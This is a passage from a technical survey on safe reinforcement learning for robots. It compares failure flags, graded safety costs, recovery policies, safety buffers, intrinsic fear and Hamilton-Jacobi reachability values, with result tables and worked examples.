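| Plain PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 11.3 |
| PPO with flag penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 29.2 ± 9.5 |
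| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 18.8 ± 1.7 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 19.5 ± 0.9 |

Compared with the flag penalty, the violation penalty reduced the collision cost by 30% and raised the number of goals reached by 20%. Its results also varied much less from run to run. Lagrangian PPO had nearly the same collision cost as the violation penalty but reached only a third as many goals. The collision cost per goal was 2.3 with the violation penalty, 4.0 with the flag penalty, 5.2 for plain PPO and 7.3 for Lagrangian PPO.

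The differences in the training rooms were smaller. By the end of training, agents trained with the violation penalty had made about 1,320 fewer unsafe decisions than those trained with the flag penalty in one comparison (an advantage of about 2.2%) and about 2,760 fewer in the other (about 4.6%). Marchesini and colleagues say only that the violation penalty's collision costs and successes in these rooms were better than or comparable to the flag penalty's.

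An unsafe decision here means one that breaks a property, and this measure favours the agent trained with the violation penalty. The agent trained with the flag penalty never received the violation score, so its training didn't directly penalise a high one. Formal verification of the finished policies has the same bias, because it measures the same thing more exactly. With fixed obstacles, the verified violation summed over the three properties was 1.11 for the violation penalty and 1.21 for the flag penalty. With moving obstacles, it was 0.31 and 0.44.

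A robot can also get a low score by rarely driving forward. With moving obstacles, Lagrangian PPO had the lowest score for driving forward into an obstacle (0.08, against 0.22 for the violation penalty), but it had not learned to navigate there. The collision costs in the unseen room are better evidence, because their definition favours neither penalty and the number of goals reached shows whether the robot was doing its task.

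### Density or expert knowledge?

Even in the unseen room, the comparison doesn't show that density caused the improvement. The violation penalty also encoded which action was wrong in which situation, using a distance fitted to the robot's turning ability, while the flag penalty included none of this knowledge. The penalties also differed in size, and Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot changed its behaviour completely when only the penalty coefficient changed. A heavier flag penalty might have closed part of the gap.

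Marchesini and colleagues ran two experiments that used less expert knowledge. In one, they replaced the carefully shaped regions with regions of the same width for every input. Performance fell but was still better than with the flag penalty. In the other, they found it hard to write any properties for a simulated drone, so they used only the automatic ones, with a width of 0.05 around each unsafe state. The violation penalty still gave the best balance of reward and cost.

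The drone experiment comes closest to removing the expert. But each of the drone's regions existed only because the drone had already entered an unsafe state there, so the agent still had to fail in order to learn. The result suggests that it helps to extend the lesson of a failure to nearby states. (Other researchers avoid hand-written rules by searching for a graded cost automatically, or by learning one from flags.)

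A cleaner test would keep the information the same and change only when the agent receives it. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* comes close to this. A network reads each recorded run step by step and predicts whether it will end in a violation, and the cost of each step is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the run ends in a violation. The changes are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9, so the last step's cost is raised to 0.4 to make the total 1. In a near miss, the prediction rises and then falls again, so the positive and negative costs cancel and the total is 0.

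The paper tested this on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm reaching past a hazard, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each task. The same training algorithm used either the original flag, the redistributed cost, or a dense cost from a classifier that had learned which steps tend to occur in unsafe runs. The redistributed cost led to the fewest violations. The paper reports a roughly fivefold reduction in both tasks, with no statistically significant loss of reward. On the highway, the critic trained on the flag predicted almost no cost even when the car was dangerously close to another, while the critic trained on redistributed costs predicted a gradually rising cost as the car approached. The classifier's cost was also dense but led to more violations, so density alone can't explain the improvement.

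This result calls for caution because it comes from only three to five training runs and because some of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty. The proof that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged adds up costs without discounting, but the training algorithm discounts them. At $\gamma=0.99$, a failure at step 200 has a weight of 0.13. Moving half its cost to step 100 raises the discounted total to 0.25.

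The other is that the recordings contained plenty of failures, because they came from policies that ignored safety, and the number of failures stayed fixed during training. The experiment shows that the agent learns better when it knows which earlier steps led to a failure. It doesn't test the problem in the 30-episode batch example, where a policy improves until it hardly ever fails and so has almost no failures left to learn from.

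It is also possible to add a graded signal so weak that it barely changes the constraint. The smoothed cost in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* leaves the cost of an unsafe state as it was. In a safe state, it is

$$\frac{\delta}{T+1}\left(e^{-\tilde h(s)}-1\right)$$

where $\tilde h(s)$ is 0 or more in safe states and larger further from danger. This is never lower than the unsmoothed cost, so a policy that meets the smoothed constraint also meets the original one. With a tolerable failure probability of $\delta=0.05$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, smoothing adds at most 0.00005 per step and 0.05 per episode, while an unsafe step costs almost 1. The robot has a reason to keep its distance at every step, but never a strong one.

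Other recent comparisons, including the experiment in which *COP-Q* lost its advantage with a binary signal, change more than the safety signal's density. The usual signal in that experiment is a point for each step the robot stays upright plus the robot's forward speed, and the binary version moved the speed into the reward. Forward speed makes the signal dense, but it doesn't measure how close the robot is to falling.

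*ShieldVLA* (2026) compared a graded cost with a collision flag, keeping the critic and the rest of the method the same. The method trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its critic controls a gate that restricts the policy where the critic predicts danger. The graded cost came from a second model that rated the danger in each scene against a rubric. Success rates were much lower with the flag in three of four environments, for example 0.31 with the flag against 0.54 with the graded cost for a wheeled robot, and 0.25 against 0.45 for a robot arm. The paper attributes this to the gate closing too early and keeping the policy out of safe states. The graded cost mainly helped the robots complete more tasks. It generally came with a higher total safety cost, although it did better on both measures in one navigation task. The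 rubric also brought in outside knowledge about what looks dangerous, much as the hand-written properties did.

A graded signal can also lower the cost by making the agent do less. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added danger scores from a vision-language model to constrained training, with a filter that accounted for the model's confidence. On a simulated racing route, removing the filter raised the cost in the last stage of training from 30.5 to 40.2, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.30$). None of the policies finished the route. Across the six versions tested, average cost had a 0.98 correlation with distance travelled, and the paper concludes that the lower costs largely reflected less driving.

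## The case for a graded warning with failures as the target

Subtracting a graded penalty discourages danger states even where they do no harm. Suppose the wheeled robot has to pass through a doorway 80 centimetres wide. Halfway through, it is 40 centimetres from the frame on either side, so its graded cost is 0.6. Even if it never touches the frame, it is penalized on every trip, and a heavy enough penalty will teach it to stay in one room. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by using the graded number only as a warning. They compare their method to the way people in danger remember what got them out of a similar situation and do it again. They expect the method to slow learning a little but to prevent failures while the agent is still learning, when a Lagrangian method has not yet raised its penalty.

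### A memory of past escapes

The designer has to decide where danger begins, and Hsu and colleagues do this differently for each kind of task. In their three navigation tasks, a robot reaches a goal, pushes a box to a goal, or survives among moving obstacles, and danger begins at a fixed radius around each trap. In two other tasks, a robot arm pushes a tall block that may topple and a robot hand turns a pen that it may drop. The danger zone in these two depends on the height of the object's centre of mass. In the last task, the hand turns an egg, and any contact force above 20 newtons counts as crushing it. The danger zone is a band just below that limit, so with a margin of 1 newton it begins at 19 newtons.

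After a short period of ordinary training, the algorithm does the following at every step:

1. The policy proposes an action. If the graded cost is below 0.5, the agent takes it.
2. If the cost is 0.5 or more, the algorithm searches a *safety buffer*, a store of actions that once led from danger to safety, for those recorded in similar states.
3. If the proposed action is among them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes the one that earned the highest reward.
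4. If the action brings the cost from 0.5 or more to below 0.5, the algorithm adds it to the buffer, with its reward and a few features of the state.

The features are those relevant to the danger, such as a map of the robot's surroundings, the object's vertical position and speed, or the force sensor readings. To find similar states quickly, the algorithm groups the records with *k-means clustering*. This method places centres among the records, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Hsu and colleagues use about $\sqrt{N}$ groups for $N$ records, so 400 records make 20 groups, and they regroup after every episode.

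Suppose the wheeled robot moves 25 centimetres per step and a thin post stands 45 centimetres ahead, between it and its goal. The graded cost is 0.55, and the policy proposes driving forward, which would bring the robot within 20 centimetres of the post. The matching group contains two actions that worked before: a step back, with a reward of −0.25 because it leads away from the goal, and a step to the left, with a reward of 0. The algorithm ranks escapes by reward, regardless of how much each one lowers the danger, so it replaces "forward" with "left". This puts the robot 51 centimetres from the post at a cost of 0.49, and the policy is in control again. Stepping back would have left the robot 70 centimetres away.

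The example also shows that the buffer lacks recorded escapes where the danger is greatest. If the robot is already 20 centimetres from the post, no single step takes it beyond half a metre, so the buffer can never contain an escape from that position. The algorithm still matches the robot to the nearest group and copies an action that worked from further away. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that one-step recovery may not be enough in complex situations and propose storing short sequences of actions instead.

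### Failures during training

They added the buffer to PPO, to its older relative TRPO and to Lagrangian PPO, and counted failures during training. The counts are relative, with the worst method in each task set to 1:

| Task | PPO | Lagrangian PPO | CPO | PPO + buffer | Lagrangian PPO + buffer | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
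| Push a box | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Survive moving obstacles | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Push a tall block | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

(The original table heads the "PPO + buffer" column "PPO+Lag", evidently a misprint, since the text describes PPO with the buffer as one of the three new versions.)

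The buffer cut plain PPO's failures by 54% to 95%. Its effect on Lagrangian PPO was less consistent. Failures fell by more than half in three tasks, by a fifth in two, and not at all in the pen task. When the obstacles moved, PPO with the buffer did better without the Lagrangian penalty.

A method with a buffer had the fewest failures in three of the six tasks. CPO had the lowest failure rate with the pen, 0.36 against 0.41 for the combined method, but it earned the lowest reward there, so it may have avoided drops partly by not turning the pen much. PPO with the buffer earned more reward than Lagrangian PPO in every task. The robots were still far from safe. Hsu and colleagues report that PPO with the buffer had a failure rate of 0.10 for the tall block, but 0.31 for pushing a box and 0.45 for reaching a goal.

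### Intrinsic fear

The method with the fewest failures in the first two tasks is also meant to detect danger before a failure, but it does not need the designer to measure that danger. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) wanted to stop agents from forgetting their mistakes. A deep Q-network, the neural-network version of Q-learning, trains on stored experience. Once failures become rare in that experience, the network forgets them and the agent starts to fail again. In one toy game, the player earns more for standing higher on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The network quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it went back to always climbing.

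The proposed remedy is a second network, the *fear model*. When an episode ends in failure, the algorithm puts the last $k_r$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer; $k_r$ is called the *fear radius*. The fear model learns to tell the two kinds of state apart and outputs a number $F(s)$ between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the target value of any action that leads to state $s'$. The danger buffer never discards anything, so the fear model can keep training on old failures.

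The fear radius acts as a warning threshold, measured in time instead of distance. A radius of 5 steps was enough for the hill. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short radius gave erratic results. The agent survived for millions of steps in some runs and failed many times in others. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. On the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that this gradation gave the agent more to learn from. They settled on a radius of 20 steps.

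In the comparison by Hsu and colleagues, intrinsic fear had the fewest failures in the goal-reaching task but also the lowest reward. They attribute this to its labels, which mark every state within $k_r$ steps of a failure as dangerous, even if the agent could easily have escaped from it. The agent therefore learns to treat such states as if they always led to failure.

The way the fear model trains probably makes this worse. Half of its examples come from the danger buffer, however rare danger really is. Suppose that 1% of all states fall within the fear radius of a failure, and that a certain view of an obstacle is ten times as common among those states as among safe ones. The true probability that this view comes shortly before a failure is

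$$\frac{0.01\times 10}{0.01\times 10+0.99\times 1}\approx 0.09$$

With equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples, a well-trained fear model outputs $10/(10+1)\approx 0.91$, ten times too much.

Lipton and colleagues prove that such a penalty, with a perfect fear model, lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$ if the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in the danger zone. In an open room $\epsilon$ is small, but the guarantee is weak for a robot whose goal lies among obstacles, because it has to spend much of its time close to them.

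Caution can't explain all the results. Among moving obstacles, intrinsic fear had a relative failure count of 0.70, far worse than Lagrangian PPO. Intrinsic fear also used different training algorithms from the other methods (deep Q-networks, or DDPG for continuous actions), so the methods differ in more than how they define danger. And it uses its graded number as a penalty, so it is closer to the method of Marchesini and colleagues than to a warning.

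### How much the graded number contributed

The safety buffer reduced failures, but this doesn't show that a graded cost was necessary. The algorithm only checks whether the cost has reached 0.5, so it responds to a cost of 0.9 exactly as it does to a cost of 0.55. The designer could replace the graded cost with a second flag that is 1 whenever the cost would be at least 0.5, and the agent would behave the same way. That flag would still warn the agent earlier than a failure flag does.

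Hsu and colleagues varied the size of the danger zone, which is the closest test to a comparison with failure flags. As the zone shrinks, the warning comes closer to the failure itself and so becomes a failure flag. In most tasks the failure rate fell as the zone grew, which supports early warning. The exception was the tall block, where they say a large danger zone could not pick out the moment when the block began to tip. The height of the block's centre of mass may be a poor measure of tipping, in which case no threshold would fix the problem.

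They also did not test the warning and the buffer separately. They could have kept the warning and made the robot brake whenever it came on, or kept the buffer and triggered it with a different signal. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from noticing danger early, remembering good escapes, or interrupting a poorly trained policy in any way. The published learning curves average only three training runs.

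It is also unclear what the combined method minimises. In describing the threshold study, Hsu and colleagues call the danger threshold the value at which the agent begins to receive "a positive constraint value". If danger states add to the total that the Lagrangian method limits, the combined method is partly a graded penalty. PPO with the buffer has no cost in its objective, so it avoids this problem and its results are clearer evidence for warnings. But without a cost, its policy also has no direct incentive to avoid failures.

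### The same risk estimate as a trigger or a penalty

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), published a year earlier, is a better test of warnings against penalties. It trains two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. When a safety critic's estimate of the risk is above a threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained only to lower that estimate, acts instead. The critic learns from failure flags, which Thananjeyan and colleagues chose because they are easier to provide than graded costs. Its output is still graded, so a designer can have a graded warning without measuring danger by hand.

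They compared this with several methods that add the critic's estimate to the training objective, for example by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. All these methods started with the same kind of critic, trained beforehand on the same recordings of deliberate failures. The main difference was whether the estimate acted as a trigger or as a penalty. In six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, Recovery RL achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per failure as the next best method. On a real surgical robot steering around obstacles, it achieved about 3 times as many, based on three runs.

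The penalty methods generally completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but failed much more often. They were also harder to tune, since their results on one task depended strongly on the weight of the penalty, while Recovery RL had few failures over a range of thresholds. But only Recovery RL had a second policy devoted to safety, so part of its advantage may come from how well that policy rescues the agent.

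Results on a block-picking task suggest that Recovery RL depends heavily on its recovery policy. It clearly beat the other methods when the recovery policy planned ahead using a learned model of the environment, but did much worse when the recovery policy had no such model, even though the warning system was the same. Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already active when failures occurred, so the warning had come but the policy could not prevent the failure. They see this as encouraging because the same warning could call a human supervisor.

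*SafeExplorer* (2026) measured this directly by replaying the recovery policy from every state that had triggered it and counting how often the robot survived. A simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy survived 91.3% of the time with the full method and 70.4% without a component that evaluates runs by their outcome. Both versions used the same recovery policy, but the full method had taught the main policy to stay where recovery was likely to work. On two robots with a reliable recovery policy, the component made almost no difference. These figures come from one representative run per robot and version.

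Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, kept the recovery policy fixed and varied only the warning, which is the kind of test missing from the work on the safety buffer. Their robots pulled the middle block out of a stack, carried a nut to a peg or, on a real robot arm, plugged in a USB connector. Like Recovery RL, they trained the critic on flags. Their critic also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high for actions unlike those in its training data, and the recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. The numbers of unsafe events during training were:

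| Trigger for recovery | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Risk, ordinary critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| Risk, new critic | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty, new critic | 154 | 310 | 15 |

The final policies trained with the last method also succeeded most often in all three tasks. The new critic's risk estimate was no more useful on its own than the ordinary critic's, so the improvement came from also intervening when the estimate was uncertain.

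Shithil and Liu tested how well each critic could tell unsafe runs from safe ones, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5. On the nut task, the ordinary critic scored only 0.52, yet a recovery policy triggered by its warnings still prevented a fifth of the unsafe events. Much of that benefit probably came from handing control to a cautious policy trained on human demonstrations, regardless of what triggered the handover. The safety buffer's results may have a similar explanation.

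### Setting the warning threshold

Each of these methods needs a threshold low enough to leave time to act but high enough to avoid repeatedly interrupting a safe policy. In the doorway, where the graded cost is 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 triggers a recovery on every trip. Leaving the graded cost out of the objective avoids the penalty, but a badly chosen threshold can still cause these interruptions or delay the warning until it is too late.

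In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) show how a robot can get stuck when an obstacle stands between it and its goal. The task policy drives the robot forward, the recovery policy backs it away, and the robot shuttles back and forth at the edge of the danger zone. Some of their robots got stuck this way even after training had converged.

Wang and colleagues also compared a trigger based on the distance to the nearest obstacle with a critic trained on flags. The critic led to more reward and fewer violations, which they think is because it also takes the proposed action as an input. However, they trained a separate recovery policy for each signal, so the comparison is not only between triggers. Another critic, which learned from the recovery policy's own behaviour, did worse than the distance trigger. A learned warning can therefore be better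 or worse than a measured one, depending on the experience it was trained on.

Shithil and Liu set their thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each task. The resulting risk thresholds were 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65, so a value that suits one task may not suit another. Changing both the risk and the uncertainty thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task. This suggests that the robots remain useful when the thresholds are somewhat off, but the success rate doesn't measure how often unsafe events occur, which the thresholds are meant to prevent.

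Some methods derive the threshold from theory. In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) add up the discounted cost $V(x)$ that a backup policy would incur from state $x$. Suppose every unsafe state has a cost of at least $\hat c$ and no cost is negative. Since the first term is the cost of $x$ itself, $V(x)\ge\hat c$ in every unsafe state, so any state with a total below $\hat c$ must be safe. A failure flag meets these conditions, but Lederer and colleagues point out that it gives training no useful gradient, because a small change in the action usually leaves the flag at 0. They recommend a graded cost and accept that it may rule out some safe states.

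A limit on the total graded cost may rule out many safe policies. If the wheeled robot drives along a wall at a distance of 60 centimetres, its graded cost is 0.4 per step. At $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted total approaches $0.4/0.01=40$, far above the cost of 1 for touching the wall, although the robot is in no danger. With a binary failure flag, the total would be 0.

Lederer and colleagues also prove how far below the limit the total has to stay. Let $\bar\xi$ be the largest total that still guarantees safety and $\xi$ a lower target. If the backup policy keeps the next state's total at or below $\xi$ on average, using an average that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, then the probability of crossing $\bar\xi$ in one step is at most

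$$\delta=e^{-\beta(\bar\xi-\xi)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives bad outcomes more weight. With $\beta=5$ and a gap of 1, this is about 0.7% per step. Over 100 steps the guaranteed probability of staying safe is then only $(1-\delta)^{100}\approx 0.51$, so a long task needs a wider gap or a stricter average.

*RECREG* (2026) lets the task policy act as long as a backup policy could still keep the probability of failure within a chosen limit. Recovery RL instead applies its threshold to a prediction of what will happen if the task and recovery policies keep sharing control. A slow robot in the doorway can stop at any moment, so with a good backup policy, *RECREG* would leave the task policy in control. As the backup policy improves, it can rescue the robot from more situations, so the method allows more of the task policy's actions. Early in training, however, the method may overestimate what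 the backup policy can do and allow unsafe actions.

Dawood and colleagues do without a threshold. Their regulator multiplies each component of the action by a factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and it learns to minimise

$$\beta\,Q_c(s,\rho a)-\lambda\log\rho$$

where $Q_c$ is the predicted future cost of the scaled action, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The second term stops the regulator from shrinking every action to nothing. Suppose there is one component and the predicted cost is proportional to the size of the action, with a value of $q$ at full strength. The best factor is then $\lambda/(\beta q)$, or 1 if that is smaller. With both weights at 1, a predicted cost of 2 halves the action and a cost of 4 cuts it to a quarter. Here the size of the graded number matters, as it does not in the safety buffer. But scaling can only weaken an action. If a robot is already rolling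 towards a wall and the policy proposes to accelerate, the regulator can reduce the acceleration but can't turn it into braking.

### What the policy learns from an override

When a recovery action replaces the one the policy proposed, the training algorithm has to attribute the result to one of the two actions. Suppose the wheeled robot's policy proposes "forward" and the recovery system turns the robot left instead. Recovery RL records the left turn as the result of "forward" for the task policy, as if the recovery system were part of the environment. The policy then learns that proposing "forward" in front of a post doesn't move the robot forward. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the executed action instead, their robot hardly ever completed its task, apparently because the policy kept proposing actions whose results it was never trained on.

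The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action, which is the accurate record of what happened. Dawood et al. and Shithil and Liu both store that action. A policy trained as in Recovery RL may always depend on the recovery system, because it has learned that driving at a post takes it safely to one side.

Replacing actions also causes a problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because their updates assume that the policy chose every action in the batch. Hsu and colleagues use the standard update even though the buffer has replaced some actions. *SafeExplorer* proposes a policy update that remains unbiased when this happens.

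Wang and colleagues tested what a policy had learned by switching the recovery system off. A policy trained without any safety method had an average cost of 15.8. After training with recovery, the cost was 8.0, so the policy had learned some caution from the overrides. They then added a training bonus for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's when the predicted risk was high. This lowered the cost to 4.3 or 5.8, depending on how the bonus rose with risk, and reduced reward by about 5%. Overrides were still needed during training, since agents that received the bonus without them had more violations. The bonus also returns the graded risk prediction to the training objective, but only to influence which action the policy proposes in danger. The robot is not penalized merely for being close to an obstacle.

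## The case for signed safety margins judged at their worst moment

A car is 8 metres from a wide wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs $v^2/2a=100/10=10$ metres to stop. The car will hit the wall whatever the driver does, but a car parked in the same spot is just as far from the wall. A warning that comes on at 5 metres would be too late for the moving car, and one that comes on at 10 metres would also come on for every car parked within that distance. Present distance alone therefore doesn't measure risk. The fourth approach starts from the same distance but scores a state by the worst margin that follows it.

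### The smallest margin on the path

Let $h(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, positive when safe and negative at failure. For the car, it is the distance to the wall, with distance beyond the wall counted as negative. If a policy $\pi$ takes the agent through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the value of that path is its smallest margin:

$$V^\pi(s_0)=\min_{t\ge 0} h(s_t)$$

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the highest value that any policy can achieve from there. The best the driver can do is brake fully, which would stop the car 2 metres beyond the face of the wall, so $V=8-10=-2$. From 12 metres away, the value would be $+2$. A positive $V(s)$ means that some policy avoids failure forever, and a negative one means that none does.

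The worst moment is either now or later, and the agent can influence only what comes later. The best value therefore obeys a Bellman equation with a minimum where the usual one has a sum:

$$V(s)=\min\left\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

Control engineers call this kind of analysis Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the type of partial differential equation that the value satisfies in continuous time. The full version, used in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also assumes that a disturbance such as wind pushes the system in the worst possible way at every moment. Engineers traditionally solve the equation on a grid of states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need $10^{12}$ points. Reinforcement learning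 replaces the grid with a neural network trained on experience, and the largest learned example in the survey has 112 state variables, based on laser readings.

### What discounting gains and loses

Like the binary Bellman equation, this one can have several solutions. For a car with a dead engine 3 metres from the wall, the next state is the same as the current one, and the equation becomes $V=\min\{3,V\}$. Any number up to 3 satisfies it, including −100. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by mixing in some of the present margin:

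$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\left\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

With the discount, $V=3$ is the only solution for the dead car. Discounting makes the equation a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, which approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Discounting makes the value less accurate. It gives the present margin extra weight, so the discounted value is never lower than the true one, and a state from which failure is unavoidable can look safe. For the moving car, with time steps of a tenth of a second, the true value is −2, while the discounted value is about −1.3 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about +2.8 at $\gamma=0.9$. At the lower discount factor, the critic would therefore rate the car as safe even though it is certain to crash. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this discount as ad hoc because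 it is part of the update rule and does not come from any objective defined over a whole path.

A common remedy is to raise $\gamma$ during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this improves accuracy but makes training less stable, because the contraction weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For each update, its algorithm draws a random number of steps $n$, averaging $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 at $\lambda=0.99$ (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the Lagrangian multiplier). It takes the worst margin recorded over those steps and includes the critic's estimate of what follows only with probability $\delta^n$. Keeping $\delta$ below 1 preserves the contraction, while raising $\lambda$ improves accuracy. The paper reports tests on simulated and real humanoid robots that had to balance and avoid obstacles. In these tests, the critic located the edge of the safe region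 and estimated margins better than one trained with the equation of Fisac and colleagues. The paper's labels assume that a robot still safe at the end of a recording would have stayed safe.

Another remedy is to include the discount in the definition of a path's value. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues did this first, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, and also obtained a contraction. But according to *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, their safe set can still be too large or too small because late failures count for less.

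Later versions choose the discount so that it can't change the sign. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) does this for tasks that combine reaching a goal with avoiding failure, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) shows learned values that differ in size from the undiscounted ones but change sign in the same places. The simplest form appears in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), which multiplies the margin $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$:

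$$V_\gamma(s_0)=\max_\pi\min_t\ \gamma^t h(s_t)$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, this gives the moving car a value of about −0.3, which has the right sign but is no longer a distance in metres. That method covers only a limited time ahead, so it can also omit the discount.

### The sign decides and the size helps

Without discounting, only the sign of the margin affects which states count as safe, so failure remains the criterion, as it is with a failure flag. The designer's choice of scale does not change what the agent may do, because doubling every distance doubles $V$ without changing its sign.

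Judging a trajectory by its smallest safety margin avoids the trouble with adding up a graded cost. When the wheeled robot drove along a wall at a distance of 0.6 metres, its discounted graded total approached 40, though it was in no danger. Its smallest margin is 0.6 metres however long the wall is, and 0.4 metres in the narrow doorway. Both margins are positive, so a constraint of $V^\pi(s)\ge 0$ permits both paths, and the robot gains nothing by staying further away.

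The critic can still learn from the size of the margin. At 8, 9, 10 and 11 metres, the moving car has values of −2, −1, 0 and 1, so the value of a near miss reflects how close it was to the boundary. The size also matters when failure is unavoidable. The car hits the wall at 4.5 metres per second with full braking, for a value of −2, and at 7.7 metres per second with half braking, for a value of −12. If the episode ends at contact, a failure flag gives both crashes the same total.

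A reachability method can work without the size of the safety margin, as So, Ge and Fan (2024) show in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*. They add two numbers to the agent's state. One is a marker that records safety as a yes or no, changing from −1 to +1 at the first failure and never changing back. The other is a graded quantity, a budget for a resource such as fuel. An attempt succeeds if the agent reaches its goal without failing or exceeding the budget. In simulation, the trained agents reached their goals about as often as the best competing method and used up to 57% less of the resource.

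### Reward where safety is possible

A car trained only on a safety value would learn to stay parked. In 2022, Yu and colleagues combined the safety value with a reward in *reachability-constrained reinforcement learning*, which Ganai and colleagues describe in detail. In states from which some policy can stay safe forever, the agent maximises reward subject to $V^\pi(s)\ge 0$. Everywhere else, it maximises $V^\pi(s)$ to make the worst violation as small as possible, so the moving car should brake fully even though it will crash. The designer no longer has to choose a cost limit, which usually takes some tuning in a CMDP.

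Nobody knows in advance from which states the policy can be made safe, so the algorithm learns this with a separate Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. If the policy can be made safe from $s$, the multiplier settles at a finite value. If not, it keeps growing until the penalty outweighs any reward, and training in effect only reduces the worst violation. The critics have to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Yu and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning rates, the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

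Judging a path by its worst moment works less well after a failure. Suppose a robot has strayed 30 centimetres into a forbidden zone. Its smallest margin is already −0.3 metres, so leaving the zone gets the same score as staying there forever, as long as the robot goes no deeper. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method, RESPO, minimises the total cost when the agent is outside the safe region. Unlike the smallest margin, the total keeps getting worse until the agent returns to safety, so it gives the agent a better incentive to leave.

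### An emergency manoeuvre on a slippery road

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, applied a learned reachability value to a problem much like the braking example, except that the car can steer. The car has to swerve around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane without skidding. Their margin combines the car's distance from the obstacle with a measure of how far the car is from losing stability, and it stays close to whichever is worse.

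Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a real car. After adding mirrored and shifted copies, Jiang and colleagues had about 4.4 million recorded steps, from which they trained a value network with the equation of Fisac and colleagues at $\gamma=0.99$. In the result, the unsafe region in front of the obstacle grew longer as speed rose from 10 to 15 metres per second, which a cost based only on distance would miss. They then turned the value into a cost. With positive values meaning safe, it is

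$$c(s)=\min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ -\frac{V(s)}{\epsilon}\right\}\right\}$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how negative the value must be for the cost to reach 1. A close pass costs nothing if the car can still get away. The steering policy maximised reward under a limit on the total of this cost, using the improved Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. The design is therefore a hybrid: a minimum over time determines each step's cost, but the algorithm adds the costs up and allows a total of 1.0.

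They compared it in simulation with two variants, one that used the present margin instead of the learned value and one that used an ordinary Lagrangian update, over ten random seeds:

| Cost based on | Lagrangian update | No collision | Reached the target | Mean steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | Improved | 100% | 100% | 0.093 |
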